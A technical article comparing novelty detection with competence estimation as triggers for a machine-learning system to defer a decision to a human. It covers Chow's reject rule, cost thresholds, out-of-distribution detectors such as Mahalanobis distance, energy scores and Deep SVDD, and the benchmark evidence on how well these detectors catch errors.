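# Novelty detection and competence estimation as triggers for handing a decision to a human

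## Why an unfamiliar input is not the same as a likely failure

An automated system that makes decisions for people can often pass a case to someone else instead of deciding it. A program that reads medical scans can leave a scan for a radiologist, a driverless taxi can ask a remote worker to confirm a manoeuvre, and a language model that screens loan applications can send one to a loan officer. This is called deferral, or handoff, and whoever takes over is called the expert. The expert is usually a human, although many experiments use a stronger model instead. Because the expert's time is scarce, the agent (the system that acts or defers) needs a trigger, which consists of a score for each input and a threshold that determines when to defer.

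The score that triggers a handoff can be a novelty detector's measure of how unlike the training data an input is, or a competence estimate, which measures how likely the agent is to get the input right. The two differ on many inputs, but people easily confuse them because learned models tend to get worse as inputs move away from their training data. An agent with the wrong trigger can overwhelm its experts with cases it would have handled, or let through mistakes on inputs that look ordinary.

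### Four cases

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes novelty from failure by defining two sets of inputs. The model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right. The other set contains all inputs from the same distribution as the training data. These are in-distribution, or familiar, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar. A perfect novelty detector flags every OOD input, while a perfect failure detector flags every input outside the model's scope. Only the correct failure flags depend on the model, so if an engineer swaps the network for a better one trained on the same data, those flags change and the correct novelty flags stay the same.

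Guérin and colleagues take most of their illustrations from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and from a neural network that labels 93.7% of the unaltered test photographs correctly. The network labels an unaltered photograph of a cat correctly, so that input is familiar and handled well. It mislabels an unaltered photograph of a frog from the same test set, so that input is familiar but handled badly. Guérin and colleagues then turned up the brightness. At the strongest setting, one cat photograph is far brighter than anything the network normally receives, but the network still labels it a cat, so that input is unfamiliar but handled well. As an example of an input that is unfamiliar and handled badly, they suggest a frog shown to a classifier whose only classes are cat and dog.

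A trigger based on novelty correctly lets the agent decide on the plain cat and hands the frog among cats and dogs to a human. But it also lets the agent decide on the mislabelled frog, which reduces safety, and stops it from deciding on the bright cat, which reduces availability (the system's readiness to deliver correct service).

The frog among cats and dogs is a new-class input, so the model must be wrong because the correct answer is not among those it can give. The bright cat is a case of covariate shift, a change in the look or source of inputs that leaves their correct answers within the model's range. If every unfamiliar input were a new-class input, novelty would guarantee failure, though a novelty detector would still miss mistakes on familiar inputs. Under covariate shift, the likelihood of failure depends on the size of the shift. Raising the brightness in three steps lowered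 the network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. Guérin and colleagues ask whether images from the first step should count as OOD when the network still gets four fifths of them right, and they find no principled threshold.

A case similar to the bright cat occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power failure darkened traffic signals across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a human for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It also acknowledges that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that the resulting delays added to the congestion. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the taxis froze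 and caused traffic jams. Waymo's count does not separate crossings that a human confirmed from those that a car made alone, so we cannot tell from it how many requests were needless. It does suggest that the cars could handle most of the dark signals they met.

### What acting costs and what asking costs

Once errors and human labour both have prices, the choice between acting and deferring becomes a short calculation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, set it out for agents based on language models. Let p be the probability that the agent is right about an input, E the cost of an error and L the cost of the labour when a human takes over. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and E if it is wrong, which averages out at (1 − p) × E. Deferring costs L every time. The agent should therefore defer when (1 − p) × E is greater than L, which rearranges to

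p < 1 − L/E.

If an error is four times as bad as taking up a human's attention, the agent should act on its own only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 90% if an error is ten times as bad, and to 98% if it is fifty times as bad. If the two are equally bad, the threshold drops to zero and the agent should never ask.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost if the agent's estimate of p is calibrated, meaning that the agent gets right, for example, 80% of the inputs to which it gives an 80% chance of success. Overestimating p by a fixed amount has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount. If an error costs 10 and a deferral costs 1, the threshold is 90%. An agent that overstates its chances by ten percentage points computes 92% on an input where its real chance is 82%, so it acts at an expected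 cost of 1.8 when deferring would have cost 1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, an older paper on pattern recognition, shows that a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals once a classifier's probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

The rule is much older than language models and comes from work on machines that read printed characters. *A pattern identification system using linear decision functions* (Griffin, King and Tunis, 1963) describes how it arose. An early reader called ERMA compared the magnetic signal from each printed symbol with the ideal signals of fourteen known symbols, and rejected the symbol when no match was clear enough. Its designers could make it stricter to reduce wrong readings by rejecting more symbols, but they had no theory of how strict it should be.

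Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated character recognition as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow assumed that each symbol produces signals with a known probability distribution, and assigned a penalty to every outcome, smallest for a correct reading, larger for a refusal and largest for a wrong reading. For a given signal, each symbol has an excess, which is the average penalty for naming that symbol minus the penalty for refusing. The machine should name the symbol with the smallest excess, and refuse if every excess is positive. Chow proved that no other rule has a lower average penalty. The rule reduces to a simple threshold if the penalty is zero for a correct reading, E for any error and L for any refusal. The excess for a symbol is then proportional to (1 − q) × E − L, where q is the probability of that symbol given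 the signal. The machine therefore refuses exactly when the largest q, which is its chance of being right if it answers, is below 1 − L/E.

Chow's later paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives a general relation between the error and reject rates, and shows that the error rate follows from the reject rates alone. Relaxing the threshold very slightly admits new inputs that all have almost the same probability of error, which is the probability at the threshold. Adding up the expected errors from each such step, from the strictest threshold to the one in use, gives the total error rate without checking any answers. This again requires the probabilities to be correct.

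Some organisations cannot measure an hour of human work and a misread scan in the same units. They can instead fix the error rate they will tolerate among accepted inputs and maximise coverage (the share of inputs that the agent handles without deferring), or fix the coverage and minimise errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) show in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best policy in either case is still to rank inputs by expected error and defer those above a cut-off, with at most a random choice for inputs that fall exactly on it.

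How common or rare an input is does not affect Chow's decision. In his formula, the overall frequency of a signal multiplies every symbol's excess by the same factor, so it cannot change which excess is smallest or whether any is negative. An agent with a correct p should therefore hand over the inputs on which it is unreliable and handle the rest, regardless of how familiar they are. Novelty is useful only as evidence about p, when the agent has no better estimate.

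### A thousand inputs

An invented example illustrates how good unfamiliarity can be as evidence of error. An agent receives 900 familiar inputs and 100 unfamiliar ones. It gets 5% of the familiar inputs wrong (45 errors) and 30% of the unfamiliar ones (30 errors). Each error carries a penalty of 10 and each deferral a penalty of 1. The example assumes that the human is always right, which is not true of real reviewers.

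If the agent never defers, its 75 errors cost 750. If it defers on every unfamiliar input, the human's work costs 100 and the 45 remaining errors on familiar inputs cost 450, for a total of 550. A perfect failure trigger would defer only on the 75 inputs that the agent would get wrong, at a cost of 75. Now suppose that the agent gets only 5% of unfamiliar inputs wrong, the same rate as for familiar ones. Deferring on every unfamiliar input still costs 550, but never deferring now costs 500, because the human's work costs 100 and prevents only five errors, which would have cost 50.

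| Policy | Cost if 30% of unfamiliar inputs fail | Cost if 5% of unfamiliar inputs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 750 | 500 |
| Defer on every unfamiliar input | 550 | 550 |
| Defer on everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defer only on inputs that would fail | 75 | 50 |

Novelty works here as a coarse competence estimate. It sorts inputs into two bins, with success rates of 95% and 70%, and deferring on the second bin helps because the 90% threshold happens to fall between those rates. When both bins have a success rate of 95%, the sorting gives no information about failure, and the agent would do better to ignore it.

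No real trigger can match the bottom row of the table, which would require knowing the outcome of each attempt in advance. A finer estimate of competence can still close much of the gap. In the 30% case, 100 hard but familiar inputs might account for 36 of the 45 errors on familiar inputs. If an agent can recognise these hard inputs and defers on them as well as on the unfamiliar ones, labour costs 200 and the nine remaining errors cost 90. The total of 290 is a little over half the cost of deferring on novelty alone.

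Research papers usually report precision and recall rather than costs like these. Precision is the share of deferrals on which the agent would have failed, and recall is the share of the agent's failures that the trigger catches. In the 30% case, the novelty trigger has a precision of 30% and a recall of 40% (30 errors out of 75). In the 5% case, precision falls to 5% and recall to 10%. By the cost rule, at least when the human makes no mistakes, a batch of deferrals lowers the total cost if its precision exceeds L/E, which is 10% here.

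Both measures depend on the threshold. To compare scores without choosing one, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The result depends on which cases count as positive, so a paper can report a perfect AUROC for a detector that predicts failures no better than chance. In the example, the novelty trigger flags every unfamiliar input and nothing else, so its AUROC is 1 if the positives are unfamiliar inputs. If the positives are the agent's failures, the same flags give about 0.66 in the 30% case and exactly 0.5 in the 5% case.

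### Ambiguity and distance

Statisticians separated the two grounds for refusing an answer long before deep learning. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls them ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer. The classes may overlap there, or the model may be too simple to fit the true relation, and more training data may not help in either case. Novelty rejection covers inputs too dissimilar to the training examples. These can arise because no training set covers every situation, a sensor breaks, conditions change over time, or somebody builds an input to mislead the model. The survey also gives an older name for novelty rejection, distance rejection, which it credits to a 1993 paper by Dubuisson and Masson on decision rules with incomplete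 knowledge of the classes. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) makes the same division in nearly the same words.

Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, describe two rules for refusing to classify an input. Ambiguity rejection is Chow's rule, which refuses when the probability of the most likely class is too low. Distance rejection refuses when the density of the input is too low, meaning that similar inputs hardly ever occur under any class the model knows. They point out that Chow's rule cannot detect unknown classes, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose two equally common classes produce measurements that follow bell curves of standard deviation 1, one centred at −1 and the other at +1. A measurement of 0 is ordinary, with a density of about 0.24, but it is ambiguous because each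 class has a probability of one half. At a measurement of 10, the density is around 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, yet the probability of the class centred at +1 is within a few billionths of one. This is because the formula only compares the known classes with each other, and the measurement is much less improbable under one than under the other.

If the two curves describe the world completely, acting at 10 is correct. Distance rejection protects against cases where they do not, either because there is a third class or because the curves are inaccurate that far out.

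Neural networks share this weakness. A classifier normally turns its raw scores, one per class, into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The largest is called the maximum softmax probability. Guérin and colleagues recount that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2017 as a score for rejecting inputs, and tested it on spotting both OOD inputs and errors. It takes the place of the top probability in Chow's rule. The classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to divide a total probability of one between cat and dog even when the picture shows a frog. The split may be even, in which case the agent defers, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

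A system's structure limits which kind of rejection it can perform. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separated rejector, a filter that screens inputs before they reach the model. It works with any model and is easy to add, but it typically supports only novelty rejection because it can't access the model's output. Ambiguity rejection needs a rejector that uses the model's prediction, and such a rejector is only as good as its confidence measure.

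Distance rejection can correctly flag a catalytic converter as unfamiliar without showing whether it is good or bad. Boatas and colleagues had sensor data for a fresh converter and for one aged to the legal emission limit, but ageing others to points in between would have been too expensive. A half-aged converter therefore matched neither reference and counted as unknown, although they knew it was still good. Distance rejection could not distinguish it from a converter far worse than the legal limit, so they marked out two regions by hand, one between the references for unknown but good converters and one beyond the bad reference for worse ones. The monitor could then judge converters unlike any in its data, because its designers had added their own knowledge of converter condition to the density estimate.

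## How novelty detectors score an input

The monitor for catalytic converters measured novelty by estimating the density of its sensor readings. Density is much harder to estimate for images. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and no training set has enough photographs to show how densely each part of a 3,072-dimensional space is populated. Novelty detectors for neural networks instead use a simpler method to reduce each input to a single number, usually using an already trained network.

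An engineer then sets the threshold by running the detector on familiar inputs kept out of training. If 10,000 of these are sorted from most to least familiar, a threshold just after the 9,500th accepts 95% and defers on the other 5%. The agent can start work with this threshold before anyone has recorded a failure or collected an unfamiliar input, which is the main advantage of novelty triggers over estimates learned from past mistakes. But the threshold only controls how often the detector stops familiar inputs. How many unfamiliar inputs it accepts depends on which ones it encounters. Researchers measure this on test sets as FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

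### Distances and spheres

A network that classifies images first converts each image into a list of numbers called features, from which its last layer computes one raw score per class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far the features of a new input lie from those of the training classes. They average the features of the training images in each class k to get a centre μₖ. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how much the features vary around their centres and how they vary together. For an input x with features f(x), the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

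D(x) = minₖ (f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ)

The inverse covariance gives more weight to displacement in directions where familiar inputs vary little. Suppose the features vary independently, with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A shift of 5 adds 0.25 to D in the first direction and 25 in the second. If the features of each class follow a normal distribution with this covariance, a large D means the input has a low density under even the nearest class, so rejecting inputs with a large D is distance rejection applied to features.

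Lee and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers from the SVHN data set as unfamiliar inputs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, the plain distance detected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the maximum softmax probability. Altering each input slightly and combining distances from several layers raised the distance method's detection rate to 96.4%. Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* (2025) rescales every feature vector to the same length before computing distances. Kim and Yoon's *MahaVar* (2026) also uses the variance of the distances to all the class centres, since a familiar input should be much closer to one centre than to the rest.

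These distances require class labels. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, describe a method called Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) that needs only a collection of normal examples. It trains a network φ to map them into the smallest possible sphere around a fixed centre c. For n examples and a sphere of radius R, training minimises

R² + (1/νn) × the sum over all examples of max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²)

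plus a penalty on large network weights. The first term rewards a small sphere and the second charges for examples left outside it. A new input's score is its squared distance from c, and it counts as anomalous if it falls outside the sphere.

Training sets the threshold, R². Shrinking R² by a small amount lowers the first term of the objective by that amount but raises the second by m/(νn) times as much, where m is the number of training examples already outside the radius. Shrinking R² therefore stops reducing the objective once m reaches νn, so setting ν to 0.05 leaves at most about 5% of the training examples outside. A simpler version has no radius and just minimises the average distance to the centre. *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* (2026) uses this version and computes the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate from a second training set.

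A network can get a perfect training result by mapping every input to c, but the sphere then has a radius of zero and the detector detects nothing. Ruff and colleagues prove that this solution is optimal if training can also move the centre, or if any layer of the network contains a constant term, so they fix the centre in advance and remove the constants. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) report in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that Deep SVDD still maps everything to a single point if training goes on too long.

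### Ensembles and classifier outputs

Several networks can learn the same training data equally well and still give different predictions on other inputs. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks, five by default, on the same examples. Each network starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different order. For a new input, they average the networks' class probabilities and compute the entropy of the average, which is the sum of −p × log p over the classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share.

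They measure disagreement separately, by adding up each network's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average (how far its probabilities depart from the average ones). Disagreement can vary while the entropy of the average stays the same. If one network is certain that a picture shows a cat and another is certain that it shows a dog, the average is 50% for each class, its entropy is 0.69 and the disagreement is 1.39. If both networks give 50% to each class, the average and its entropy are the same, but the disagreement is zero.

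In one test, an ensemble of networks was trained on handwritten digits and then given letters. Adding networks raised the entropy of the ensemble's predictions on letters, while entropy on digits stayed low. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. The networks in an ensemble can therefore agree on an input from a class that none of them was trained on.

A single classifier is cheaper, and its maximum softmax probability already gives one score. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, point out that softmax discards information, because adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raw scores of 12 and 4 give a top probability of 0.9997, and so do raw scores of 7 and −1. Their alternative keeps the overall level of the raw scores z₁ to zₙ:

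energy(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The energy score is the negative log of the summed exponentials of a classifier's logits. Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, so a higher energy suggests an unfamiliar one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an unfamiliar image of a house number have top softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Across six unfamiliar data sets, using energy instead of softmax probability lowered the average FPR95 (the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when 95% of familiar ones are accepted) from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and softmax had the higher AUROC on two of the six data sets, including house numbers.

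### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model assigns a density p(x) to every possible image, and training raises the density of the training images. A detector can use low density as a sign of novelty without needing classes or a classifier, but some unfamiliar images can get higher densities than familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* when they trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs. They report densities in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. The training photographs averaged 3.386 and held-out CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464. This small gap illustrates why engineers should set thresholds on data kept out of training. Images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions, the density of a typical house number was therefore higher than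 that of a typical held-out photograph by a factor of around 2 to the power of 3,300.

A detector that deferred on low density would have accepted the house numbers and been more likely to defer on ordinary photographs. Two other kinds of generative model ranked the data sets the same way, and models trained on pictures of clothing gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. But Glow trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10.

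Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to the location and variance of the two data sets and to the curvature of the model's density. A simple calculation shows how variance can produce it. Suppose a model correctly describes familiar images as 3,072 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the centre, where every measurement is 0, but small deviations in thousands of dimensions add up, so nearly all familiar images lie at a distance of about 55 from the centre. Images from a foreign collection with the same mean and half the standard deviation lie at a distance of about 28, where the density is higher. Their log density is on average 0.54 bits per dimension higher than that of the familiar images. House numbers similarly vary less than CIFAR-10 photographs.

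*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is foreign depends on the ratio between its density among foreign inputs and its density among familiar ones. A generative model of the familiar data estimates only the second density. In the paper's example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred at 0 and foreign values follow one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar values treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although foreign values are far more common at 2 than at −2. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left treats higher values as more suspicious and gets 0.92, the best possible.

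One proposed remedy flags inputs that are atypical rather than improbable. In the calculation with 3,072 measurements, the centre has the highest density, but its distance of 0 is highly atypical. Li and colleagues object that whether an input is typical depends on which property the detector checks. If it checked the average of the measurements instead of the distance, the centre would look typical.

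### Atypical features and uncertain labels

Li and colleagues extend their objection to detectors built on classifiers. Distance in feature space measures how atypical an input's features are, while output entropy, energy and maximum softmax probability reflect how uncertain its label is. They argue that neither kind of score shows whether the input comes from another distribution, because training a classifier only on familiar classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else.

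Their smallest example uses a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it does with 95% accuracy. It can do this without learning anything that separates a cat from a dog. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. A score computed from the outputs has the same problem, because the outputs are calculated from the features.

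Li and colleagues tested how much of the error a better score could remove, using two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the thousand classes), Textures (patterned surfaces) and iNaturalist (plants and animals). For each combination of network and unfamiliar image set, they trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learned from labelled examples to separate the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones. No deployed detector has such examples in advance. They then tested each oracle on images it had not seen.

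Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder sets. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible for any method that uses the same features, although their experiment shows this only for linear methods. But when Lee and Kang (2026) ran a similar test on ImageNet networks in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network raised the average AUROC only from 0.989 to 0.991.

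Much of the error beyond this limit came from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues found the directions in which the familiar and unfamiliar features together varied most, and kept whichever number of them, between 32 and 256, gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over ten percentage points on average, and for the transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the right directions depend on the unfamiliar data, so an engineer who has only familiar data cannot know which to keep. With the smaller transformer, a selection that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

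The scores based on outputs failed in two ways. Some familiar ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network is rightly uncertain. The scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about striped textures as about familiar photographs. Across 14 networks and the three unfamiliar sets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

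The same argument applies to ensembles. With unlimited familiar data, every network would give the same answers and disagreement would disappear, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues illustrated this with a classifier that represents uncertainty about the weights in its last layer. As they gave it more training data, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a single network with fixed weights.

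Another remedy is to show the network some unfamiliar images during training. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for anything else. It put bottles and cans in the third class, but not hamsters and mice. A related method, outlier exposure, trains the network to be uncertain about a large set of unrelated images. This improved detection on most sets of new-class inputs, but it cut accuracy under covariate shift by more than ten percentage points, so an agent trained this way would misclassify more inputs like the bright cat.

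### Where the detectors do well

A score can be a useful guide to novelty without measuring it directly, and on some benchmarks these scores are close to perfect. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) compared detectors fitted only to familiar data with a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar data. For a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, the plain Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.999, the same as the classifier. On most sets of new classes that resembled the familiar ones, the best detector trailed the classifier by 0.02 to 0.10. The largest gap was on a network that sorted newsgroup posts, with posts about Mac hardware as the unfamiliar class, where the detector scored 0.595 and the classifier 0.882.

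Balachandran treats the result as support for Li and colleagues and gives a short proof of why the gap persists. The Mahalanobis score of a foreign group depends on the group's distance from the familiar data, scaled by their normal variation, and not on its direction. If the group differs mainly in a direction where familiar inputs already vary a lot, its distance stays small. A classifier can learn that direction from labelled examples, but a detector fitted only to familiar data lacks the information to identify it.

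Some apparent failures come from faulty benchmarks. Balachandran traced an AUROC of 0.326 to a test on scanned documents in which memos counted as unfamiliar although they were in the training data. After retraining without memos, the same detector scored 0.911. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) reports that in ImageNet tests, many of the images labelled unfamiliar that detectors accept most confidently seem to show familiar objects, or objects that are very hard to tell from familiar ones. Textures is among the sets with known overlap, which weakens the evidence that Li and colleagues draw from it. Overlap matters less for ImageNet-OOD, which leaves out classes that overlap with the thousand familiar ones. Detectors using the output scores still accepted between 45% and 86% of its unfamiliar images, depending on the network and the score.

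Newer methods improve on the older ones. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* introduces PRISM, which combines features from early and late layers of a network, compresses them and measures distance. In one comparison, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.935 and an FPR95 of 24% for PRISM, against 0.884 and 39% for Mahalanobis++. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.706, and energy had 0.607, far below its 2020 results. The ranking of methods depends on the data. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that on large benchmarks, scores of this kind level off when the unfamiliar classes resemble the familiar ones.

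Lee and Kang investigated whether some reported gains come from fitting detectors to the test. Several methods, including the combination of layers by Lee and colleagues, tune their weights on unfamiliar images. Researchers usually check such a detector on other images from the same unfamiliar data set, so a detector that has only learned to recognise that data set will pass. Lee and Kang also tested each detector on a data set left out of the fitting. They compared these detectors with VarRatio, a score that needs no unfamiliar data. VarRatio is the logarithm of the distance to the nearest class centre minus the logarithm of the variance of the distances to all centres. It beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks.

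| Detector | ImageNet, usual check | ImageNet, new data set | CIFAR-100, usual check | CIFAR-100, new data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, no fitting | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Linear, 13 summary scores | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Linear, all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

The table gives average AUROCs. On CIFAR-100, the detector with the best reported score is the worst of the three on an unseen data set. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation set did not cause this harm. The bottom row also affects how we should interpret the oracle experiment, because Li and colleagues' oracle was a linear classifier fitted and tested on the same unfamiliar data set. Part of its lead over real detectors came from being fitted to that data set, and better scoring cannot recover that part for an agent whose unfamiliar inputs aren't known in advance.

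All of these results come from images and text. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings on networks that predict the properties of materials. Every detector fitted without unfamiliar examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance (0.5). Classifiers trained with labels averaged only 0.54, so in most settings the features seem to contain little information about the shift that any score could use.

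## How many errors a perfect novelty detector would miss

A novelty trigger can let errors through because its detector fails to recognise unfamiliar inputs, or because unfamiliarity is a poor guide to error. Guérin and colleagues isolated the second problem by simulating a perfect novelty detector. Benchmark images are labelled as coming from the familiar test set or from elsewhere, so the researchers used those labels as the detector's output. They then counted how many of a network's errors it would catch.

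### A simulated perfect detector

Guérin and colleagues used three image collections as familiar data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) and the SVHN house numbers. They paired each collection with nine unfamiliar sets. Three had new classes, three had the familiar test images after brightening, blurring or pixelating, and three had adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to make the network fail. They tested two types of network on each of the 27 pairings, which gave 54 test cases. The networks differ in scope (the inputs each gets right), but a perfect novelty detector would flag the same inputs for both.

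Every flag on a new-class image was correct, because the network cannot classify these images correctly. But the median recall across the 18 new-class cases was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. All the missed errors were on familiar images. Recall was lower under covariate shift and attack. Precision also dropped, because the networks classified many of the altered images correctly.

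Suppose a network with the accuracies from the brightness example receives 1,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs and a brightened copy of each. It misclassifies 63 of the unaltered photographs, and a perfect novelty detector misses all 63 errors because it flags only the copies, however bright they are.

| Brightness | Accuracy on the copies | Errors on the copies | Recall of all errors | Precision |
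|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 80.4% | 196 | 76% | 20% |
| Second step | 55.2% | 448 | 88% | 45% |
| Third step | 37.9% | 621 | 91% | 62% |

Guérin and colleagues used the second step in their experiment. A detector that treated the first step as familiar would miss another 196 errors, while treating it as unfamiliar would give the 20% precision in the table.

Having people label images doesn't settle which ones count as unfamiliar, because people and networks don't always find the same images difficult. Guérin and colleagues offer one unambiguous definition, in which a set of images is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This definition depends on the network and applies only to whole sets, so it can be used to detect a decline in performance over time but not to decide whether to hand a particular image to a human.

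Recall also depends on how often the agent meets something unfamiliar. If half of its inputs belong to new classes and it gets 6.3% of the familiar ones wrong, a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of its errors. If new classes make up 10% of inputs, the figure is 64%, and at 1% it is 14%. The benchmark result is therefore too high for an agent whose inputs are mostly familiar.

### Choosing and fitting a real monitor

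Guérin and colleagues also tested six real monitors. Four used the classifier's outputs: the maximum softmax probability, the energy score, and each of these combined with ReAct, a method that caps unusually large feature values. The other two were the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest possible boxes around the features of the training images and flags any input outside them.

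Pairwise comparisons across the 54 cases ranked the monitors differently for finding unfamiliar images than for finding errors. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for unfamiliar images, so an engineer who relied on a novelty benchmark could overlook the monitor that caught the most errors. The comparison somewhat favours the other five monitors, because each used the threshold that maximised its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), which an engineer cannot find without knowing the right answers.

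A monitor meant to catch errors should also be fitted differently from a novelty detector. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training photographs. A novelty detector should accept these photographs because they are familiar by definition, but a failure detector should not use them as examples of safe inputs. Their features often lie far from the rest of their class, so including them stretches the boxes. When Guérin and colleagues fitted a simple version of Outside-the-Box only to correctly classified training images, its average recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77. Its average precision stayed at 0.68 after rounding, although a statistical test detected a slight decline. The gain is small, but it takes almost no extra work because the training labels already exist.

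### Softmax confidence under different shifts

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues make the same objection to OOD detection as a task in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022). The stated purpose of most OOD detection papers is to detect a classifier's failures, but they test their methods against an "outlier" label that has nothing to do with the classifier. Such a test rewards a method for accepting familiar images even when the classifier gets them wrong. Jaeger and colleagues accept the label for problems such as anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier and so no errors to count.

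The benchmark compared 13 scores from four research fields whose methods had rarely been tested against each other. Its images came from six collections, including wildlife camera photographs and slides of human tissue. Besides familiar test images, it included corrupted images, new sub-classes (such as a breed of ape absent from the training photographs of apes) and new classes.

Their measure was AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve. To compute it, one ranks the inputs by confidence and averages the classifier's error rate on the top-ranked inputs over every level of coverage, which is the share of inputs the classifier handles. Lower is better. Unlike AUROC, AURC also improves when the classifier makes fewer errors overall.

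None of the published methods beat the maximum softmax probability across the whole range of shifts. Either its plain version or its average over 50 runs, with random parts of the network switched off in each, was at or near the top on familiar images and under every shift except new classes. The table shows the AURC, as a percentage, for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
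|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New sub-classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The Mahalanobis distance helped with some new classes but was worse on house numbers and much worse on new animals in the wildlife photographs (36.0% against 26.7%). Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the common OOD methods are useful only for a narrow range of shifts.

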